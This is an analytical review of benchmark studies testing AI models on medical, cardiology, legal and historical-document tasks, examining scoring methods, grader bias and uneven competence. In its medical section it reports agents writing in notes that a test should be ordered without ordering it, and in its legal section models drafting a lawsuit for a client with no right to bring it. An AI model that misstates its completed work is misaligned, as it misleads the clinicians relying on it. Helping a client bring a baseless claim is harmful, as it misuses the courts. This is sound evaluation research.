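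The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks per attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. A task counted as complete only if the model passed every checkpoint, and tasks had 6.7 checkpoints on average. A model with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete about 46% of such tasks. GPT-5.5's score is therefore compatible with doing most steps well, though a single failed step may still harm a patient.

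GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks on all three attempts, about 29% on one or two, and failed about 43% every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 10% all three times, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. The repeated failures may form a pattern if those tasks have something recognizable in common.

The type of task partly predicts where agents fail. Treatment planning was consistently the hardest. Excluding GPT-5.5, the best score was 23.5% on treatment planning and 43.6% on diagnosis. A treatment plan is open-ended and has more parts that an agent can omit, so the gap in scores resembles the one between naming a disease and completing a list of possible diagnoses.

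Medical specialty is a less reliable guide. GPT-5.5 completed nearly 60% of its attempts in endocrinology but 29.2% in nephrology and urology, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.3%. The published percentages are consistent with 13 tasks in endocrinology and eight in nephrology and urology, each attempted three times. If so, Claude had one more success than GPT-5.5 in 24 attempts. Even the gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst specialties could easily be due to chance.

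About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. That share depends partly on how many checkpoints of each kind there were, so it doesn't prove that reasoning was harder than finding data or placing orders. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In another common error, the agent wrote in its note that the patient should have a test but never ordered it, so a colleague who read only the note would think the work was done.

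### Thirteen tasks in cardiology

Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *CardioBench*, compared a wider range of tasks within cardiology. They gave seven models 2,263 items based on records from a Shanghai hospital and did not let them use search or calculators. The ethics questions were multiple choice. For all other questions, the score combined an overall rating of the answer's quality with a key-point score, which was the share of key points listed in advance by cardiologists that the answer contained. The table gives the seven models' average score on 11 of the 13 tasks, and how many points higher the overall rating was than the key-point score.

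| Task | Average score (out of 100) | Overall rating minus key-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Combining test reports into a summary | 86.4 | 16.9 |
| Managing long-term medication | 75.0 | 22.6 |
| Writing admission records | 74.7 | 23.2 |
| Lifestyle advice for long-term patients | 70.2 | 31.6 |
| Calculating risk scores | 68.8 | 24.7 |
| Spotting an emergency early | 63.9 | 39.5 |
| Communicating with patients | 62.1 | 52.7 |
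| Managing an emergency | 60.8 | 52.1 |
| Reading heart scans | 45.2 | −1.1 |
| Ethics questions | 17.3 | none |
| Reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 17.3 | 1.8 |

The remaining two tasks, diagnosis and treatment planning, together averaged about 60.5. Scores varied far more by task than by model. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 62.6 over all 13 tasks, about nine points more than the worst, Grok 4.3, which averaged 53.2. The best and worst tasks were 69 points apart. No model led on every task, and Grok 4.3 was best at writing admission records despite its low average.

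The low ethics scores probably reflect a problem with the test more than the models' knowledge of ethics. Each of the 215 questions had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The models scored between 15% and 20%, which is within the range that guessing would produce on that many questions. Models that can manage a heart patient's medication probably know something about informed consent, and a faulty answer key or an error in processing the answers would produce the same scores. Li and colleagues call for experts to check the key before anyone draws strong conclusions.

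The ECG result is more convincing. All seven models did badly, the best scoring 20.2, and the two measures agreed. Cardiologists read ECGs routinely and probably wouldn't find the task much harder than writing up an admission, though this is an assumption because no doctors took the test. ECG reading is still the clearest candidate in these studies for uneven competence in the strict sense.

Of the 18 models that Rao and colleagues tested with images, seven did significantly better on questions that included one, such as a chest X-ray or an ECG, and none did significantly worse. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but those images came with a full case history, while Li and colleagues gave the models an ECG and very little else. A model may be able to infer from the history what an ECG should show, so a doctor who tries it on ECGs from familiar, well-described patients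 could get a much too favourable impression of how well it reads them.

### Uneven graders

Automated graders are also unevenly competent, which affects the scores they give. They seem to do well at judging whether a diagnosis is right. Nori and colleagues had physicians at Microsoft mark 112 diagnoses that their automated grader had also marked, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. The physicians disagreed with the grader on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for the doctors' diagnoses and 0.70 for the AI's. The lower figure is little cause for concern, because this statistic falls sharply with each disagreement when nearly all the answers are correct.

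Plans and conversations are harder to mark. In Li and colleagues' test of emergency management, the overall rating averaged 86.8, but the answers contained only 34.8% of the cardiologists' key points. The automated grader may have overrated fluent, well-organized plans. The list of key points may also have been so detailed that a competent doctor would skip many of them, or the matching process may have missed points that were worded differently. Li and colleagues recommend checking the ratings against human judgement, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

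The gap almost disappears for ECGs and heart scans, where an answer either names the finding or doesn't. This fits the contrast between Vidgen and colleagues' grader, which mostly checked for specific facts, and HealthBench's disputed criteria. Liu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by having a program check the records system for the orders an agent had placed, but they still needed a model to grade much of the reasoning and the written notes.

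Omissions caused most of the severe harm in Wu and colleagues' cases, so if automated graders do overlook missing steps, they are least reliable on the errors that matter most. A developer who trained or selected models by such ratings could get plans that read better but still omit essentials such as the defibrillator. A hospital can guard against this cheaply by having its own doctors list the essential steps for a few dozen cases before they see the model's answers.

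## Tests of models on legal work

In 2025, the testing company Vals AI published two comparisons of AI products with practising lawyers. The first, in February, covered seven tasks based on the work of large US law firms. According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, the AI products did better at summarizing documents and at answering questions about them, where the best product scored 94.8%. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), with 79.7%, and at researching company filings, with 70.1%. The lawyers received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were part of a study.

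Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and only one AI product attempted the filings research. Its score of 55.2% is weak evidence about how other products would have done.

The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, came out in October. Three specialist legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law. Accuracy counted for half the score, citing valid sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%.

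The lawyers came from a US firm and had experience of legal research. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI, but could not ask follow-up questions. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' short, direct answers may have left out points in the reference answers. If so, the 69% partly reflects how lawyers write, and a client might have been happy with some of the answers that lost marks.

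The test did not include the three largest AI research platforms. LawSites reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that vLex agreed to but then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group.

Lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. They had an advantage on complex questions about several jurisdictions, although these were harder for everyone except ChatGPT, and there were only 14 of them. According to the report, the AI products outscored the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 75% of questions and trailed by an average of 9 on the rest. That would give AI an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was 5 to 9, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated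 differently.

### Answers that must be complete

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. Fifteen attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, each with a rubric averaging about nine criteria. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered them, using tools to search the web and case law. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations were verified.

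One question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company wants to stop paying the finance firm that owns them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the question. Claude cited eight valid authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria, while Kimi met all 12 but cited no authorities.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass rate, 42.9%. It earned 85.4% of the available marks, so the low all-pass rate doesn't mean that models had become worse at research since 2025. Still, about 41% of failed answers across all the models missed at least one of the criteria that the attorneys had weighted most heavily. Only 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed the citation check, which covers faults like the fabricated citations found in court filings.

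Success depended heavily on the tools available to the model. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of the questions, so a lawyer who tries a model without search will learn little about how well it does research with it.

The average all-pass rate was 44.2% on health law, 32.2% on administrative law and 14.9% on family law. The gap between health and family law is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points for health law and 7 for family law, even after accounting for all the models answering the same questions. No lawyers took the test, and they might also have found the family law questions harder.

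Rubric length may also explain part of the gap, since a field of law can look harder just because its examiners wrote longer rubrics. The all-pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on questions with 13 or more. A model with a constant 87% chance of meeting each criterion would show a similar drop, passing 43% of questions with six criteria and 16% of those with 13.

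Questions that required models to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, are a more likely example of uneven competence. Models passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the rest. Every model did worse on them, although their rubrics were slightly shorter than average. Lawyers outperformed models on similar questions in 2025.

### Why long rubrics give low scores

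Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released a benchmark with much longer rubrics in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria. In one task, a partner asks for a memo on a $458 million acquisition. The agent must search a collection of documents for contracts that the change of ownership would affect, ignore the irrelevant files, assess each risk and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria, covering nine problems that the task's writers planted in the documents.

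Every model passed fewer than 10% of the held-out tasks in Harvey's own tests. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 7.1% and that GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%.

These figures are low largely because of the same arithmetic that applies to the checkpoints in PhysicianBench. Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. The table shows the all-pass rate for a model with the same independent chance of meeting each criterion.

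| Chance of meeting each criterion | All-pass rate with 9 criteria | All-pass rate with 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 5% |
| 97% | 76% | 16% |
| 99% | 91% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

An improvement from 97% to 99% would more than triple the all-pass rate on Harvey's tasks. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, without any sudden change in what models can do.

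In later results, models passed more tasks than they would have if the criteria were independent. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria in a held-out set of 120 tasks and passed 14.2% of the tasks. With 60 independent criteria per task, it would have passed about 2%. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks, compared with about 10% if the criteria were independent. Some of the difference may come from tasks with short rubrics. The rest arises because missed criteria cluster in particular tasks, so more of the other tasks have every criterion met. On the tasks it failed, Gemini 4 Argon missed about three criteria in 60 on average.

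The same arithmetic applies to grading errors. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a flawless memo would pass only 55% of the time. Harvey has since removed 17 impossible criteria from the held-out set. Before that, as many as 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass.

Scores also depend on the software through which a model works. Claude Fable 5 passed 14.4% of tasks in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, almost the same as in Artificial Analysis's test. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5.0% in Vals AI's version. The newer model is probably not that much worse, and Vals AI warns against comparing its results with those of other testers.

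Grupen and colleagues call their results a canonical example of jagged intelligence because a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas. GPT-5.5 led in work for regulated and emerging companies. But if the test set also had 120 tasks at the time, GPT-5.5 passed only two or three in total. A lead based on so few tasks could easily disappear in another run, so it is a poor reason for a firm to buy a second model.

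### When a near miss is a failure

Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This is a good argument for all-pass marking if every criterion is essential. In Drozdov and colleagues' study, attorneys judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer, but Harvey's rubrics also include formatting choices, which a partner could often correct in seconds.

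The right standard also depends on how the work will be used. If a memo goes straight to the client, the all-pass rate is close to what the firm needs to know. If a partner reviews it first, the time needed to find and fix faults matters more, and neither the all-pass rate nor the share of criteria met measures that. Three missing points in 60 may be quick to add once noticed, but the partner may have to reread the contracts to find a missing risk. Trials with lawyers are the way to measure how much time they still save after this review.

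All-pass marking can be too lenient in some ways. Thomson Reuters (2026), which was promoting its own benchmark, points out that an answer can cite a real authority that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and that yes-or-no criteria can miss this. Rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain, so an answer can meet every criterion and still include something false. Artificial Analysis has since changed its version of Harvey's test to give zero to any task with a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact or source that matters to the work.

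### Old cases and new law

China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law. The law in force at the time of the events normally governs a dispute, so a court that hears a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 must usually apply the old law. Exceptions include cases where the new law fills a gap in the old.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on samples from a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old law in half of the collected judgments and the new law in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims from each sampled case and had to name the legal provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions that the model named in the correct version, divided by the number that either the model or the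 court named. For example, if the court cited two provisions and the model named the same two but gave the wrong version of one, the model scored 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4 (0.70 and 0.24) and largest for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.82 and 0.01). Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code where the old law governed, while the opposite error was rare.

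A model might make this mistake because it hasn't learned the old law, or because it has learned the law but fails to apply it. Huang and colleagues used two short quizzes to distinguish these explanations. In the first, the models read the text of a provision and had to identify which of two statutes it came from. They got between 88% and 100% of these questions right, when guessing would give 50%. The second covered the rules for choosing between old and new law, and every model got more than 80% right. It had only 16 questions, but gaps in knowledge large enough to explain scores below 0.25 would still have shown up.

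The researchers then added a reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law applied retroactively. The reminder did not include any rule for choosing a version of the law, yet it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.14 to 0.47 and GPT-5.4's from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to 0.11. Adding an explanation of the rules generally raised scores less than the reminder had, as one would expect if the models already knew the rules.

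This is good evidence that missing knowledge was not the main problem, but weaker evidence that the reminder improved the models' judgement, because Huang and colleagues tried it only on old-law cases. A reminder that just pushed models toward older statutes would also have raised those scores, while lowering scores on new-law cases. Results from newer models suggest that this trade-off can occur. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to a medium amount, its score rose from 0.12 to 0.41 on old-law cases and fell from 0.79 to 0.68 on new-law cases.

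Every newer configuration still scored lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33 on old-law cases and 0.74 on new-law cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 and 0.72. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Qwen3-30B, a small model among the original nine, scored 0.29 on old-law cases without reasoning and 0.02 with it.

Drozdov and colleagues did not find the same weakness. The models they tested passed 28.7% of questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, close to the overall average. These models could look up the law, and the questions gave the date for which to answer. A preference for newer law may also do little harm when the question is what the law is now. The weakness that Huang and colleagues found affects cases about past events, which a lawyer can recognize from the dates. This makes it one of the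 most useful failure patterns to know about in legal work, at least for Chinese civil law, though it may not be as strong elsewhere.

### Rankings that change with the task

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a different set of Chinese legal tasks: 60 consultations with members of the public, 750 case analyses and 40 drafting tasks. Five of the six leading models whose mistakes the paper analysed made related errors, citing old or repealed versions of statutes.

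No model was best at everything. GPT-5 came second in consultations and twelfth in case analysis, while Qwen3-Max came third in both and thirteenth in drafting. Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, since only about five points separated the first model from the twelfth in case analysis. The drafting scores could also owe a lot to chance, because there were only 40 drafting tasks. But Qwen3-Max scored 15 points below GPT-5 in drafting and four points above it in case analysis, which would matter to a firm choosing between them.

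The models were much more alike in where they lost marks. In case analysis, all 24 scored lowest on citing the right statutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall at this task, earned 84% of the marks for stating the facts and 54% of those for statutes. GPT-5 earned 86% for facts and 34% for statutes. Lawyers would therefore be sensible to check the statutes first, whichever model they use.

Models can also rank differently on exams and consultations. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 176 exam-style questions and 473 consultations, most of them based on real users' queries. Kimi K2.6 scored 81.6% on the exam questions and 72.8% on the consultations, and most of the other strong models also did better on the exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the consultations, scoring 70.1% against 66.7% on the exam questions, and so did GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.6 therefore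 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 15 points on the exam questions but by less than three on the consultations, so a buyer who relied on exam results would greatly overestimate the difference in everyday advice.

Chen and colleagues also picked out 117 questions on which every model had scored below 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked tenth on the full set of exam questions but first on the hard ones, which the researchers present as a sign of robustness on difficult cases. Their published averages imply that only about 14 of the 117 were exam questions, so chance explains the result equally well.

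The quality of the writing was a poor guide to legal accuracy. Kimi K2.6 earned 93% of the marks for clarity and structure but 69% of those for legal accuracy. GPT-5.2 earned 86% and 38%. A client who judges an answer by how well it reads would be unlikely to notice the legal errors.

### Facts that a lawyer has already sorted

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that scores like these overstate how well AI can help people who have no lawyer. In US state courts, about three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer. Benchmark questions usually present only the relevant facts, in a sensible order, because someone trained in law has already sorted them. People who represent themselves bury important facts in long stories, leave others out and misunderstand legal terms. Other research has found that AI models do worse when prompts are long,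 incomplete or full of errors. Lou and Shin conclude that benchmarks measure models at their best, while access to justice depends on how well they handle much worse material.

Lou and Shin illustrated their argument by adding typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. They rightly make only modest claims for this experiment. It used three small OpenAI models that were already old, and an error in every second, third or fourth word is far worse than most people's typing. A paragraph about scenery is also unlike the irrelevant details of a real dispute, although Lou and Shin expect those details to be more distracting.

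Their description fits most of the benchmarks here. The attorneys working with Drozdov and colleagues wrote the facts of each question. Huang and colleagues took the facts from published judgments, in which a court had already established what happened. Chen and colleagues started with more than 50,000 real queries, but selected them partly for completeness and rewrote some unclear ones. Harvey's tasks are less tidy because the agent has to find the relevant documents among others, but someone has already gathered the files.

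Lou and Shin go too far in writing that every legal benchmark they know of uses facts prepared by lawyers, because Shi and colleagues had published an exception five months earlier. In its consultation tasks, clients tell vague or emotional stories and omit facts that would decide the case, and the model earns marks for asking about those facts. In the drafting tasks, the client's account is disorganized and may include unreasonable demands. Some models complied with such demands, for example by drafting a lawsuit for a client who had no right to bring it.

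Of the 24 models, 19 did better on these consultations than on the case analyses, where the facts were relatively clear. The opposite would be expected if messy facts were the main obstacle. But the comparison doesn't prove that messy facts do no harm, because the models were graded on finding the right questions to ask in the consultations and on reaching the right answer in the case analyses. Chen and colleagues' results support Lou and Shin a little more, since most strong models scored lower on consultations than on exams, but the rubrics differ there too.

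The argument matters less for law firms, whose lawyers sort the facts before asking a model anything. For other users, it is plausible but largely untested. A proper test would give models the same dispute twice, once in the client's own words and once as a lawyer's summary, and mark both answers against the same rubric.

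## Tests of models on humanities research

Historians usually have to gather facts from unsorted sources, such as a faded letter or a register in an unfamiliar script. They read the source, extract what they need, perhaps translate it, and then judge what it shows. A misreading can affect every later step.

### Reading printed sources

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the true text.

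Suppose an account book reads "Paid Ann Moor £165" and a model transcribes it as "Paid Anne Moon £15". The model has added an *e*, mistaken an *r* for an *n* and dropped a 6. With three errors in 18 characters, counting spaces, the error rate is 16.7%. On an otherwise perfect page of 2,000 characters, the same three errors would give an error rate of 0.15%, though the page would still have the wrong name and the wrong sum. An error rate of 1% on such a page means 20 errors, which do little harm in common words but a lot in names, dates and sums.

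In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the later eighteenth century. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average error rate of 3.36%, but its rate on single pages ranged from 0.14% to 20.95%. Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program, had a rate of 21.55% on a sample of the pages. A program trained on pages from the same collection had a lower error rate than Gemini, at 1.83%.

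Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose to 9.35% when it was given one line at a time instead of the whole page. The model probably uses the surrounding text to work out unclear letters. This usually helps, but it can also make a model write likely text instead of what is on the page.

Levchenko measured two errors of this kind. The first is failing to preserve letters typical of the period, which a model may replace with modern ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.83% of these letters wrong, about three times its overall error rate. The second is inserting letters that were already obsolete when the book came out, which GPT-4o did in 59% of files. Levchenko suggests that models have learned to associate archaic letters with old texts in general, without learning which letters belong to which period.

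### Handwriting

Humphries and Leddy (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times on 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The model's character error rate was 1.67% when they counted every difference, and 0.69% when they ignored capitals, punctuation and other ambiguous cases. They found no invented passages. On the strict measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 4.28% and OpenAI's model 16.81%. The choice of model therefore made a tenfold difference in error rate on the same pages, whereas scores in the cardiology tests depended much more on the task than on the model.

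Humphries and Leddy compare these results with a study from the 1980s, in which experienced typists averaged an error rate of 0.95% and novices 3.2%. The strict score is probably the fairer comparison, and it puts Gemini 3 Pro between the two groups. But the typists were copying typewritten text, which is easier to read, so the model may well be better than this suggests. A proper human baseline would require typists to transcribe the same 50 documents.

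Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, dispute the claim that models have solved handwriting recognition. They work for Teklia, a text-recognition company, and tested models on 453 images in 29 languages, from medieval prayer books to First World War letters. Proprietary models such as Gemini 3 Pro gave the most consistent results, but accuracy still varied substantially between scripts and layouts. On ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 41.8% and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 5.0%, three times its strict rate on the English documents.

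Medieval handwriting is difficult even for programs built to read it. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, describe one trained on 120,000 lines of French and Latin. Its word error rate was 16% for Textualis, a formal book script, and 28% for the more fluid Cursiva. A more recent evaluation they cite found that off-the-shelf models, including some trained on medieval manuscripts, were far from a general solution but a good starting point for further training.

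Settings may explain part of the difference between the two tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Boillet and colleagues left the models on their default settings, while Humphries and Leddy found that Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate with its reasoning set to the minimum. Differences between the documents probably explain the rest. Historians who test the same model on different sources could therefore reach opposite but valid conclusions.

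### Errors that look right

An average error rate can hide a few very bad pages among many good ones. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models they could run on their own computers. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning did best on a typical page, with a median error rate of 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%. DocTR, an older kind of program, had a median of 5.74% and a mean of 10.23%. Qwen was much better on most pages but slightly worse on average.

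On its worst pages, a model might skip whole passages or repeat the same few characters over and over, often after a long row of dots. In an extreme case from *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters for an 11-character line in which a scribe had stretched out a pen stroke. That line raised the model's error rate on one collection from 18.9% to 74.3%.

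A historian would notice these failures at a glance but would find it much harder to spot a plausible word that isn't on the page. Qwen 3.6 silently corrected the misspelling "avejas" (bees) in one Uruguayan document but preserved "permamentes" in another, so its corrections were not even consistent. Gardella and colleagues warn that wrong names can seriously distort a document while barely changing its error rate. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for a civil rights archive, likewise reports fluent and broadly accurate transcripts that were less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places.

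Humphries and Leddy attribute 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors to changes that made the text more predictable, such as standardized spelling, and 6% to mistakes in names and numbers. Names and numbers are also a small part of most documents, so their small share of the errors doesn't mean the model rarely gets them wrong.

Having a second model correct the transcript often makes it worse. Levchenko found this when the second model was given only the text, not the image. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) also found this. In that study, a model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

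Comparing models' transcripts and leaving the corrections to a person works better. In a follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcript with those of two other models. Gemini's transcript had 139 errors in 10,060 words, excluding capitals and punctuation. At least one of the other transcripts differed from it in 374 places, including 106 of the errors. About 28% of the flagged words were wrong, versus about 0.3% of the rest. Someone who checked only the flagged words, about 4% of the text, could correct 76% of the errors.

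The other 33 errors were words that all three models got wrong in the same way. In about a third of these, the models corrected the writer's spelling, for example by changing "Mooss" to "Moose". Three others were misread dates or numbers. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate transcription when the original spelling is odd than when the word is ordinary. The method also requires several models that can read the script, so it may be less useful for medieval manuscripts.

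### Turning pages into data

Many historians want a table of facts more than a transcript. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, Griesshaber and Streb (2025) used 9,562 pages of patent registers to build a dataset of 306,070 German patents from 1877 to 1918. Each page had 20 to 50 entries in two columns, many of them in Gothic type. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the entries. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped rejoin entries that ran across columns or pages and extracted each patent's number, holder, location, title and date.

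To test the method, research assistants entered one page from each of the 41 volumes by hand. Many of the differences between their version and the models' were the assistants' mistakes, such as skipped entries and swapped digits. The assistants then corrected their work to produce a reference version. Measured against this reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower character error rate than the assistants' original version on 27 pages, the same rate on one and a higher rate on 13.

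The assistants' extracted facts matched the reference in 95.8% of fields and the models' in 95.1%, but these figures leave out entries that had no close match in the reference version. The assistants failed to match 27 of the 1,385 entries and the models seven. If every field in those entries counts as wrong, the models score 94.6% and the assistants 93.9%.

The models did better on patent numbers and worse on titles, largely because they did not reproduce the long *s* of old German type, an error that might not matter to an economic historian. But Griesshaber and Streb refined their instructions to the models on the same 41 pages they used for scoring, so results on the other pages may be somewhat worse.

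The model also made five serious errors on the test pages. In one, it invented part of a patent's title, and in another it replaced "Versteinung" (petrification) with "Verkoksung" (coking). At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 1,100 such errors before any cleaning, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Such errors would hardly affect a count of patents by year, but they could mislead someone tracing a single inventor.

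The structure of the registers made some errors easy to find. Every patent should have its own number, so when the model read a faint "609" as "600", a duplicate appeared and an assistant could correct the number. Historians could similarly use the totals in an account book to check the transcribed entries.

Running the models on the entire register cost $1,196. The assistants took about two hours per page, so entering it all by hand would have cost about €245,000 at the German minimum wage. The saving is still very large even though this comparison leaves out much of the human work that the project needed. Producing and correcting the 41 test pages took about 164 hours, which would cost about €2,100 at the same wage, more than running the models.

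Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, report a similar difference in cost for a directory of American doctors, at about €0.03 per page by machine and €14.70 by hand. They don't know how many errors the manual version contains, so they describe their results as agreement between the two methods, not as accuracy. The distinction matters in the German study too, where Griesshaber and Streb would have blamed the models for the assistants' mistakes if they had treated the first manual version as correct.

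### Translating old texts

Any errors in the transcript carry over into the translation. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to translate medieval Latin manuscripts, warns that text invented by a model could cause serious misinterpretation when the source is rare or fragmentary. Readers who know little Latin need the translation most and are least able to check it against the original.

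While preparing a set of questions on Chinese history for *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues tried using models to help write the reference answers. The models had trouble supplying the grammatical subjects that old Chinese texts leave out. A sentence might record an official's dismissal and then an appeal, without identifying who appealed. The historians ended up writing every answer themselves. This is useful expert testimony, but the paper gives no error rate.

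Scoring translations automatically is difficult because a good translation may use different words from the reference translation, while one that omits "not" may look almost identical to it. Experts can mark errors of meaning separately from matters of style. Having the model translate each passage twice, once from an accurate transcript and once from its own, would show how much of the error comes from misreading.

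### Historical judgement

Gao and colleagues' main work was ProHist-Bench, a benchmark of 400 questions about the exams China used to select officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 rubric criteria, about 27 per question. The 18 models had to explain a term, set out facts or argue a point for 360 questions, and write the kind of essay that exam candidates once wrote for the other 40.

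The researchers scored the 360 answers in two main ways. BERTScore measures how similar an answer's words are in meaning to those of the reference answer. The rubric score adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, subtracts penalties for faults such as invented sources, and divides the result by the points available. If an answer earns 25 points out of 80 and loses five for an invented source, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

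Qwen3-Max had the highest BERTScore, 75.0, but a rubric score of only 17.7. Qwen3-235B had the highest rubric score in the main results, 28.1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7 in the main results but 29.3 in the paper's detailed results, so it isn't clear which model came first on the rubric. BERTScore barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones here. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B had almost the same BERTScore, 72.7 and 72.5, but rubric scores of 2.7 and 28.1. An answer can discuss the right subject in the right vocabulary and still lack most of the facts a historian would expect.

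Low rubric scores don't necessarily mean the models know less than historians. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also answered questions, with and without reference books. The table shows their average rubric scores and those of the two best models, apparently on a smaller set of questions.

| Task | Historians without books | Historians with books | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
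| Explaining terms | 35.0 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Setting out facts | 22.0 | 52.0 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| Historical reasoning | 31.0 | 56.0 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Average | 29.3 | 60.7 | 34.2 | 34.0 |

Both models did slightly better on average than historians who relied on memory. Their advantage came from factual questions, and they were about level with the historians on the other two tasks. Historians with books did far better than either model. Gao and colleagues write that the best models are competitive at historical reasoning but lag far behind these historians on terms and facts. The scores only partly support this, because the best model trails historians with books by 37 points on terms, 22 on reasoning and 12 on facts.

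The rubrics are demanding. They grade the explanation of a single term on 18 criteria on average, and even historians with books earned only about three-fifths of the points. The automated grader, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the models tested and came second, so its own score is somewhat suspect.

Scores on the essays were much higher. A model had to write like a Qing dynasty candidate, following a strict traditional structure and avoiding characters that were taboo because they appeared in an emperor's name. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1. Gao and colleagues consider this the most difficult task, and many modern historians would probably agree. The higher scores may not reflect uneven competence, because the essay rubric mainly rewards correct form and period style, and a model could earn most of the marks without having much to say.

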